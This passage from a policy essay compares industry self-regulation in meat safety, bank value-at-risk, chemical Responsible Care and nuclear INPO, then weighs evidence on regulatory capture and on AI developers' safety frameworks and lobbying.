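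Hospital records offer less evidence that the rule helped. *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly* (Chui, Webb and colleagues, 2009) examined 27,790 hospital stays between 1991 and 2004. The national rate was already falling before the rule began to take effect in 1997, and it fell no faster afterwards. The decline sped up on the Pacific coast but stopped in one southern region. These records cover *Salmonella* from every source, including eggs and vegetables, so they could hide an improvement in chicken. They also can't show what would have happened without the rule.

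One reason for the modest results is that the law applied HACCP to raw chicken, which has no equivalent of the cooking step that made the method work so well for canned soup. Stier and Sperber, who strongly support HACCP (Sperber helped introduce it at Pillsbury), say it was never realistic to expect the method to rid raw meat of germs.

The regulator also lost a way to penalize companies. When Supreme Beef, a Texas company, repeatedly failed the *Salmonella* tests, officials tried to withdraw their inspectors, which would have closed the plant. A federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that they could not do this based on the *Salmonella* tests alone, since the bacteria might have already been in the meat the company bought.

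Officials turned to publicity, raising the possibility in 2003 of publishing each plant's results, sorting plants into three categories from 2006, and naming the mediocre and poor ones online from 2008. Ollinger, Wilkus and colleagues (2017), in *Public Disclosure of Tests for Salmonella*, found that the share of contaminated chicken samples fell by about 60% between 2006 and 2010. Half of that fall came by 2008, so plants seem to have begun cleaning up when they learned they were likely to be named. Poor performers almost always improved the next year, partly by chance, because a plant with an unusually bad set of samples will usually do better next time. Ollinger and colleagues could not separate the effect of publicity from that of stricter demands by large buyers. Whatever the cause, the improvement let the regulator cut the limit on contaminated carcasses from 12 to 5.

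Critics of the tougher limit pointed out that human salmonellosis had not declined along with contamination (WATTAgNet, *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness*). The regulator replied that growing contamination in other foods could have hidden the benefit. Williams, Ebel and colleagues later summarised more than 650,000 government samples in *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry* (2020). They found that contamination had fallen overall since 2000, but unevenly, and they could not establish why from the data.

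### Banking: value-at-risk

In the early 1990s J.P. Morgan's chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, wanted a one-page report at the end of each day on how much the bank could lose. His staff developed value-at-risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in a hundred. In 1994 the bank published its method and much of its data for free under the name RiskMetrics, and many other banks adopted the method. J.P. Morgan later spun off the team as a separate company that sold risk software and advice.

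Suppose a bank holds $100 million of shares whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%. If returns follow a bell curve, losses will exceed 2.33 standard deviations on one day in a hundred, so the one-day VaR is $2.33 million.

The hard part is estimating the standard deviation, σ, which changes over time. RiskMetrics updated it every day with this formula, where r is the day's return:

σ²(tomorrow) = 0.94 × σ²(today) + 0.06 × r²(today)

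A day's influence on the estimate halves about every 11 trading days. The formula reacts quickly when markets become rough, but the effect of those days also fades quickly, so the same shares appear much safer after a few quiet months.

The Basel Committee, in which bank regulators from the main financial centres agree on common rules, proposed a fixed formula for trading risk in 1993. Large banks objected that their own models were more accurate, and in 1996 the committee let them use those models, with their supervisors' approval, to calculate the capital they needed. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer. The rules required banks to calculate a ten-day 99% VaR from at least a year of data and hold roughly three times that amount in capital. For the $100 million portfolio, ten-day VaR is $2.33 million multiplied by the square root of 10, or about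 $7.4 million, so the required capital is about $22 million.

A bank that found a model with lower risk estimates could hold less capital and make more trades with the same money. The committee knew this, so it required banks to compare their VaR with their actual results. If a bank's losses exceeded its VaR on more than four days in 250, its multiplier rose, reaching a maximum of 4 at ten such days. The table shows how this would work for a bank whose true daily volatility is 1%.

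*Illustration: capital for a $100 million portfolio with a true daily volatility of 1%*

| Volatility in the bank's model | One-day VaR | Expected days of excess loss in 250 | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.33 million | 2 or 3 | 3 | $22.1 million |
| 0.85% | $1.98 million | 6 | 3.5 | $21.9 million |
| 0.6% | $1.40 million | 20 | 4 | $17.7 million |

The penalty almost exactly cancelled the benefit of understating risk by a small amount, but not by a large one, because the multiplier stopped at 4. If a model understated risk by more than a quarter, the bank saved capital even with the maximum penalty, unless its supervisor rejected the model. Supervisors had that power, so the rule depended on their willingness to use it against a large bank.

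It is less clear how many banks cheated. In 2008 the economists Pérignon, Deng and Wang reported that Canada's six largest banks lost more than their VaR on only two of 7,354 trading days, when a correct model would have produced about 74. Those banks were overstating their risk, perhaps to avoid scrutiny. But Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng found in 2017 that banks understated their trading risk more often when their capital was running low and when the financial system was under strain, which is when regulators most needed accurate numbers.

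A model built in good faith could also fail. In early 2007, a bank could use a full year of data, as the rules required, and find nothing alarming. VaR also doesn't measure the size of losses beyond its cut-off. For example, a trade might earn $300,000 on 199 days out of 200 and lose $50 million on the other. It would make money on average, and its 99% VaR would show no loss, because the $50 million loss happens less often than one day in a hundred.

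During the financial crisis, many banks' trading losses far exceeded the capital that the rules had required. In 2009 the Basel Committee added a second VaR, calculated as if markets were under severe stress, and a charge for the risk that borrowers default. It later switched from VaR to expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, to set capital. For the trade above, expected shortfall is about $9.8 million. The newer rules also require models to be tested separately for each trading desk. A bank must hold at least 72.5% of the capital that the regulators' standard formulas would require, which limits how much it can gain from a model that understates risk. Several governments have postponed these later rules.

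The best-known example of a convenient model comes from JPMorgan Chase, the successor to J.P. Morgan, which had taught other banks to measure risk. In January 2012, one of the bank's investment offices was exceeding its VaR limit on a huge position in credit derivatives. The office adopted a new model that halved its reported VaR, from $132 million to $66 million. The bank had not checked the model properly, and investigators found spreadsheet errors in it. The position went on to lose at least $6.2 billion.

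### Chemicals: Responsible Care

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The leak damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere, because most of the public did not distinguish between them. In the United States, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, observes that associations impose them on members only in industries the public distrusts.

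The Canadian chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1985, and the American trade association adopted it a few years later as a condition of membership. The program had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no required level of pollution or safety. Its code on pollution called for an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

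Companies assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association, which could expel a member but never had. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether self-regulation worked without formal penalties. They used the government's inventory of toxic releases for 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

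Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable non-members to begin with, perhaps because companies with bad records had the most to gain from a respectable label. They improved no faster than non-members, and in some tests more slowly. The slower improvement disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms or plants, so the safer conclusion is that they found no benefit. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. A member could have truthfully advertised a large reduction in pollution and given Responsible Care the credit, although non-members were doing at least as well.

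Estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme, but prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours. That would give companies a reason to follow advice about preventing accidents even if nobody checked.

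Government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, according to an early draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). The association redesigned the programme and required every member to pass an outside audit between 2005 and 2007, and then every three years. Some members complained that this would replace ethics with paperwork and cost money in a downturn, but most thought it would improve performance, according to Quality Digest.

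So far, researchers have not found that certification reduced emissions or accidents. In the published version of their paper, Vidovic and colleagues (2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. A large effect would probably have shown up in these studies, but a small one is still possible.

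The independent auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress towards them, but they did not require any particular level of emissions. A company with modest goals and tidy records could pass. Illinois's audits of AI developers will have a similar weakness.

Some evidence favours the programme. King later reported, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. The association's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) reports a 24% fall in the most serious process accidents since 2017. But it does not compare members with other companies. King and Lenox did make that comparison, and found that an impressive earlier trend owed little to the programme.

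Responsible Care did benefit shareholders. King's research found that it raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that it also reduced the damage that trouble at a member company did to the rest of the industry. This was one of the programme's aims. But companies had joined because a rival's accident could ruin them too, and as the programme made that less likely, they had less reason to care whether the rival was following the rules.

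### Nuclear power: INPO

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Devanney's *TMI Lessons* quotes a presidential commission's call for fundamental changes, above all in the attitudes of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and probably in those of the industry too. Before the end of the year, the companies that ran America's reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

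The best-known account of what followed is *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees. He drew on well over a hundred interviews and concluded that self-regulation had transformed the nuclear industry's safety. The title refers to the owners, who could all have had their reactors closed if another meltdown anywhere had turned the public against nuclear power. The owners were also tied together financially, because federal law makes them all contribute to compensating the victims of a large accident.

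INPO used several kinds of pressure:

- **Peer inspection.** Every year or two, a team that included experienced staff from other companies spent about two weeks at each plant, watching operators at work as well as reading documents. It is harder to fool someone who does the same job.
- **Private rankings.** INPO graded each plant and presented the results to the chief executives at a yearly meeting. The public never saw the grades, but an executive with a bad one had to sit in a room with people who knew about it.
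- **Insurance.** The owners' mutual insurer required INPO membership and took the grades into account when setting premiums. Since the owners jointly funded the insurer, they were partly insuring each other's mistakes.
- **The regulator.** The NRC could shut down a reactor. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", in a phrase that King and Lenox quote.

The last of these mattered when the others failed. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years without much success. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of the company's leaders, and its top executives left in 1988. Peer pressure had not changed the company, but INPO's judgement had much more influence once the reactor was idle. King and Lenox mention two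 occasions when INPO passed its own assessment to the NRC, one of which ended in a shutdown.

The industry's record improved. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output around 1980 and about 90% in the 2000s. INPO probably deserves part of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and changes in electricity markets later gave owners more reason to keep their plants running. No group of American reactors stayed outside INPO, so researchers can't compare members with nonmembers as King and Lenox did for chemicals.

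A plant can also have few shutdowns and still be unsafe. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The plant had been running well, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the problem in time.

INPO's secrecy may help plant staff speak more openly to inspectors, because their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But it also prevents people who live near a reactor from learning its grade, whereas buyers of American chicken could look up which processing plants had done badly.

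### What the four cases have in common

| | HACCP for meat | Value-at-risk | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one firm's accident harm the others? | Yes, customers avoid the product | Yes, panic spreads, but governments may rescue banks | Yes, through reputation | Yes, one meltdown could close every plant |
| Can outsiders measure the outcome? | Contamination, yes; illness from one food, with difficulty | Ordinary losses, yes; rare crashes, only afterwards | Emissions, yes, but the programme set no limit | Shutdowns, yes; the chance of a meltdown, poorly |
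| Who inspects? | Government inspectors | Supervisors, who rely heavily on the bank's model | Nobody from outside at first, later auditors of management systems | Staff from other plants, and the NRC |
| What happens to a firm that fails? | Further tests and, for some years, public naming | More capital, or loss of the model | Possible expulsion, though the association had expelled nobody by 2000 | Embarrassment, higher premiums, and possibly a shutdown |
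| Result | Less contamination, disputed effect on illness | Failed in the 2008 crisis | No clear effect on pollution, possibly fewer accidents | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns, for several possible reasons |

All four industries had reason to fear an accident at one firm, so this fear alone cannot make a norm strict. It explains why companies created or asked for rules better than it explains whether they obeyed them. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes how each company is tempted to leave the safety work to the others when a failure harms the whole industry. American reactor owners were few enough to watch each other closely, whereas Responsible Care had around 160 members in a much more varied industry.

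Measurement made norms stricter only when a rule used it. Chemical emissions were among the best-recorded outcomes in American industry, but Responsible Care set no target for them. Meat inspectors counted contaminated carcasses against a limit, and contamination fell most sharply when plants expected the public to see their results. Bank rules included a measurement, a limit and a penalty, but each bank calculated the measurement itself. AI developers are in a similar position when they design the tests used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

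Outside inspection has a mixed record too. It seems to have worked best at INPO, where inspectors understood the job and a bad report could cost a company money. Researchers detected little effect from Responsible Care's auditors. King and Lenox suggest that "informed outsiders" with real sanctions may be necessary, but they offer this as a hypothesis and warn that their study, despite covering thousands of plants, is a single case.

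Four famous cases cannot settle the question. Researchers write about norms that succeeded or failed conspicuously, and may never hear of a modest code that worked. The cases also differ in too many ways. INPO had tougher inspections than Responsible Care, but it also had fewer members, a stronger regulator and a more frightening kind of accident to prevent, any of which might explain its better record. For much of the period that Rees studied, most American electricity companies were also local monopolies that could often pass the cost of safety on to their customers. AI developers compete directly with one another, so a copy of INPO for AI might face pressures that the original did not.

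## Whose interests do these frameworks encode?

A company can profit from a safety rule that it did nothing to bring about, and it can also write a rule that serves everyone. To show that a framework favours its authors at the public's expense, a critic has to show that they stood to gain from it, that they influenced its text, and that the result was worse for other people. Critics often show only that the authors stood to gain, which is much the easiest of the three to establish.

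### What counts as capture?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his account, companies want things that only a government can provide, such as subsidies and limits on new competitors. Each company has a lot to gain from a favourable rule, while each customer loses only a little, so the companies organise better. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

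Stigler thought researchers should infer a rule's real purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They compare this to a murder inquiry, in which a bitter argument between a father and son makes the son a suspect but does not prove he did it. For example, one economist noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to workplace cotton dust limits once they complied with them, and presumed the firms valued the limits as a barrier to new competitors. Inertia or public support for the limits could also explain why the firms stopped asking.

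Carpenter and Moss ask for three kinds of evidence:

- **Public interest:** a statement of what would serve the public, specific enough for others to show that it is wrong
- **Shift:** a change in policy away from that and toward what the industry wants
- **Intent and action:** proof that the industry sought the change and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

They think the strongest American case is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until Congress abolished it. Even in that case, they doubt that anyone has fully proved the industry's role.

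The public interest is hard to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring it by the laws Congress has passed, so that capture means policy drifting away from a law's intent. This test can identify an agency that neglects its instructions, but it can't detect influence on the law itself. For example, New York's legislature passed a yearly audit requirement for AI developers and later removed it. The removal looks like possible capture when judged against the original act, but not when judged against the amended one.

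A rule can also serve the public while favouring large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones, and the costs of the 2010 US banking reforms led many smaller banks to close. Few people would abolish drug testing because it favours large companies.

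### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules win support, using the example of American laws against selling alcohol, including bans on Sunday sales. Baptists supported these laws because they thought alcohol was evil, while bootleggers supported them because the laws kept legal sellers from competing with them. The two groups didn't have to cooperate. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping it.

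The Baptists can be right even when bootleggers support the same rule, but the rule's details can reveal what each group gained. In the late 1970s the US government required new coal power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulphur coal wanted to keep customers who might otherwise have met a pollution limit by switching to low-sulphur coal. A simple limit on sulphur would have satisfied the environmentalists without protecting those producers.

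UL 4600 had supporters of both kinds. The Center for Auto Safety wanted safer cars, and Edge Case Research sold help with safety cases. But the standard lets developers use any technology and assess themselves, so the consultants got much less than a bootlegger would have asked for. Mobileye's original proposal was closer to the scrubber rule, because it would have made the company's own formula the test of safe driving. The IEEE working group changed it into something closer to the simple limit, but without the number.

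### Who gains in private standards bodies

Stigler wrote mainly about governments. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied private bodies that write rules for world markets, including ISO and the board that sets international accounting standards. They surveyed companies in Europe and the United States and found that the ones that gained were those that heard about a proposal early and could speak through an organisation that fitted the structure of the international body. Technical skill and market size did not decide which companies did well.

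For product standards, this favoured Europeans. ISO has one member for each country, and European countries usually have one national body that collects companies' views and passes information back. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, so American companies often learned of a proposal late. In accounting, the United States had the advantage because it had a single strong standard-setter. Companies that lost had to redesign their products or change their methods, while the winners changed little.

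Early involvement mattered for the driving standards too. UL 4600's drafters chose the safety case before the voters joined, and the IEEE group kept RSS's focus on assumptions about other road users even after it dropped the formula. Büthe and Mattli's findings also suggest that an American company with a good draft could do well at UL or IEEE and then struggle at ISO.

### The same questions for each framework

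| | RSS and IEEE 2846 | VSSAs | UL 4600 | AI developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted it? | Mobileye wrote RSS; a working group under an Intel chair wrote the standard | NHTSA wrote the template; each company writes its report | Edge Case Research and UL | Each developer, often using METR's ideas |
| Who voted? | Nobody on RSS; about 30 organisations on the standard | Nobody | A panel of 31 | Nobody outside the company |
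| Who was absent? | Mostly people with no automated driving product to protect | Anyone with the power to reject a report | Waymo, as of early 2023; emergency responders, until after the first edition | Rivals, users and the public |
| Who chose the parameters? | Mobileye left them to regulators, who have set few, so developers choose | There are none | The company decides how much risk is acceptable | The developer |
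| Who can check? | Anyone can check the mathematics; nobody has to check the cars | Readers, if the company gives them enough detail | An independent assessor, who may be an employee | Outside reviewers at some companies; auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
| Who is harmed if it is wrong? | Passengers and other road users, including drivers whom RSS would blame | Passengers and other road users | The same people, and emergency crews | Potentially anyone, including people who never use AI |
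| What did it leave out? | Sensing errors; crashes caused by odd but blameless driving | Test results; supervision of test drivers | A maximum level of risk; road tests with a safety driver | Most everyday harms; the probability of a catastrophe |

The people who would be hurt had little say in any of these documents, and companies chose most of the numbers. It is reasonable to suspect that the frameworks favour companies, but this doesn't prove that they harm the public. A pedestrian, for example, might well prefer a car with a UL 4600 safety case to one without.

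Several of the omissions have innocent explanations. UL's panel had no authority to decide how many deaths society should accept. NHTSA, not Uber, wrote the template that omitted the supervision of test drivers. The agency said its 12 elements reflected a consensus across the industry, which suggests that companies influenced them, but proving capture would require evidence that companies worked to keep stricter elements out.

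RSS's rule for assigning blame comes closest to meeting the Carpenter and Moss standard. Mobileye openly said that carmakers and their suppliers needed clarity about liability, wrote a rule to provide it and promoted that rule to governments. But IEEE's voters left the rule out of the binding text, so it has not become policy in the United States and falls short of the standard.

### How AI companies influence policy

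*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews about industry influence on US policy, held in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The table shows the channels that came up most often, with illustrative examples.

| Channel | Interviews | What it could look like for a safety framework |
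|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | A bill starts from the categories in a company's framework |
| Advocacy | 13 | A company lobbies for a higher threshold |
| Academic capture | 10 | A company funds research on the risks it prefers to discuss |
| Information management | 9 | A company shares only the test results that help its case |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous researchers |
| Media capture | 7 | Reporters quote companies far more often than their critics |

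Agenda-setting matters most for frameworks. Interviewees said companies could set the default standards and measurements that everyone else uses, which requires no private meetings or donations. A company that publishes the first workable definition of a dangerous model will influence later definitions even if it never lobbies for its own.

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US AI policy, though there was little federal AI law to capture at the time. Most also worried that industry influence would make rules too weak, which Carpenter calls "corrosive" capture, or prevent them altogether. Stigler's followers usually worry instead about rules that are too strict for newcomers. The interviewees' examples included companies' attempts to widen the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act and to raise its computing threshold so that fewer models counted as advanced.

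These counts show how often experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. The interviewer also showed them a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. The experts also disagreed about the public interest. They named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them.

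In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms that enable capture and looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. They found 249 instances, most often attempts to influence public debate and cases of companies breaking or stretching existing law. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation.

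The study calls capture an emergency but says it does not measure how much capture occurs. A company that breaks a privacy law has done something wrong, but it has not necessarily changed the law. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, many of the 249 instances would be reasons to investigate further, so the study is more useful as a guide to where to look for capture than as evidence that it happened.

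Companies' expertise gives them influence even without misconduct. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers rushing to deal with AI know they lack expertise and seek it from dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. Excluding the companies would leave lawmakers worse informed, so a better remedy is to pay for independent experts. Wei and colleagues recommend building expertise in government and civil society and funding it separately from industry.

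### Catastrophes and everyday harms

Most AI developers' frameworks cover a short list of severe risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the law to require tests for four such risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. The frameworks mostly leave out discrimination, invasions of privacy, fraud against individuals, and harm to children's mental health, although people already suffer from these harms.

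The main argument for a narrow scope is the size of the possible harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an event that kills a million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, and society could not undo the event or learn from it without great loss. People also have more defences against everyday harms. Someone cheated by a company can complain or sue, and laws on discrimination and consumer protection already apply. Tests for a few severe risks are easier to design than tests for everything that can go wrong with a chatbot. A framework that tried to cover every harm could become a long list of vague promises.

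But nobody knows the probability. If it is one in a million, the same calculation gives one expected death a year, and a regulator could save more lives by working on ordinary harms. Companies also have an interest in which harms the frameworks address. A threshold for biological weapons requires little of a company until a model approaches it, and it makes the product sound extraordinarily powerful. Strict rules on privacy or copyright would affect nearly every product from the first day.

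Critics say this emphasis has already weakened other protections. According to Birhane and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice became weaker at each stage of drafting until its protections for human rights were optional. They also cite an analysis of 2,000 responses on the use of AI, 68% of which raised concerns about privacy and civil rights. People with those concerns might not have chosen the companies' list.

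The definition of a catastrophe can exclude serious harm too. California's SB 53 counts deaths and injuries only if they come from a single incident. A terrorist attack that killed 60 people with a model's help could qualify, but 60 suicides that a chatbot contributed to over a year, in separate conversations, would not.

Self-interest does not fully explain the narrow scope. Many researchers with no stake in these companies also worry most about catastrophes, and the focus has worked against companies' interests, as when OpenAI slowed work on Astra. The scope could also be broader. Meta's framework covers large-scale fraud, which lies between an everyday harm and a catastrophe.

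A narrow framework does the most damage when it displaces other rules. If Congress passed a law on catastrophic risk that also cancelled state laws on AI in general, people could lose state protections against everyday harms and get no federal ones in their place. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says federal law should override state law only on the specific safety functions it covers, leaving subjects such as child safety to the states. That limit would largely answer the objection if a bill stated it clearly. *AI companies policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) reports that every leading US developer except Anthropic supported overriding state laws even without an adequate federal replacement.

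### Do AI developers want to shut out rivals?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and still advises him on science and technology, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Sacks claims that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily meet. Sacks added that an agency for approving models would create long queues and put the United States behind China. After Amodei proposed new legislation in November, Sacks made an argument that follows the theory of raising rivals' costs. He called the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but makers of small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

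Some people who want more regulation are also suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a race to the bottom is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

Amodei responds that Anthropic tries to burden the leading companies and help smaller ones. In an August 2026 post on X, he pointed to the exemptions in California's bills and to Anthropic's support for lighter testing of models behind the frontier. In a late 2025 statement, he said Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that Anthropic had tens of thousands of start-up customers and no reason to harm them.

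The exemption is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, because a company trying to crush start-ups would oppose it, and Anthropic's revenue was far above the threshold. Amodei also says that Anthropic was ambivalent about SB 1047, the much stricter bill, and objected that its exemption was too low. But the exemption doesn't help a rival just above the threshold. By August 2026 Anthropic was reportedly earning at a rate of $65 billion a year. A rule that cost $20 million a year would take 0.03% of that, compared with 4% for a company with $500 million in revenue.

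Even so, paperwork is unlikely to keep many companies out of frontier AI. If a start-up has to spend $1 billion to train a competitive model, a rule that costs $20 million to follow adds 2% to that. Delay could matter much more, because a start-up spending $50 million a month would lose $150 million during a three-month wait for approval. Sacks therefore has a stronger case against an approval queue than against audits and published frameworks.

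Waiting periods could help or hurt the leader, depending on who has to wait. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead and has to wait 75 days before using a new model to build the next one. If its rival does not have to wait, the lead shrinks to about three and a half months. If the rival must also wait when it reaches the same level, the lead returns to six months. Amodei says Anthropic prefers to slow the very best models without constraining companies that are catching up. A bill that did this would be harder to describe as protection for the leader than a bill that made everyone wait.

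The companies have also made some sacrifices. Anthropic says it gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, though that policy concerns national security more than safety frameworks. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. These sacrifices make it harder to believe that the talk of safety is only a tactic, but they were small compared with the companies' growth. Anthropic's reported revenue rate in August was more than seven times its rate at the end of 2025.

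Companies' lobbying is better evidence of their aims, and most of it suggests they want weaker rules. The September 2025 summary found that all the leading US developers opposed strong regulation to some degree. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, nevertheless observes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. Birhane and colleagues describe a political fund, co-founded by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". In November 2026 Brockman also co-wrote OpenAI's call for shared limits on AI.

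Public calls for strict laws should also carry somewhat less weight, because companies risk little by making them when Congress is unlikely to act. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) made this point in April, and VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. Anthropic's support for state bills that passed is more informative, and those bills mostly required what the company was already doing.

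So far, there is little evidence that safety rules have kept anyone out of frontier AI. There is more evidence that industry pressure has weakened them, particularly in New York, although the governor gave her own reasons for the changes. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies and investors who allege regulatory capture, since the belief that all regulation is capture suits anyone who wants no regulation.

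Sacks's warning about coordination is harder to dismiss. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". If the leading developers agreed to train new models less often, each could save billions while customers kept paying for the existing ones. The agreement might make AI both safer and more expensive. But Sacks also told the companies that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence, and such an agreement between competitors might need the exemption he told them to stop requesting.

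He would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause. The European Union will apply strict product liability to stand-alone software from December 9, 2026, so an injured person will not have to prove that the developer was careless. Liability does not require an agency or an approval queue, and it covers many everyday harms that the frameworks omit. It works less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets.
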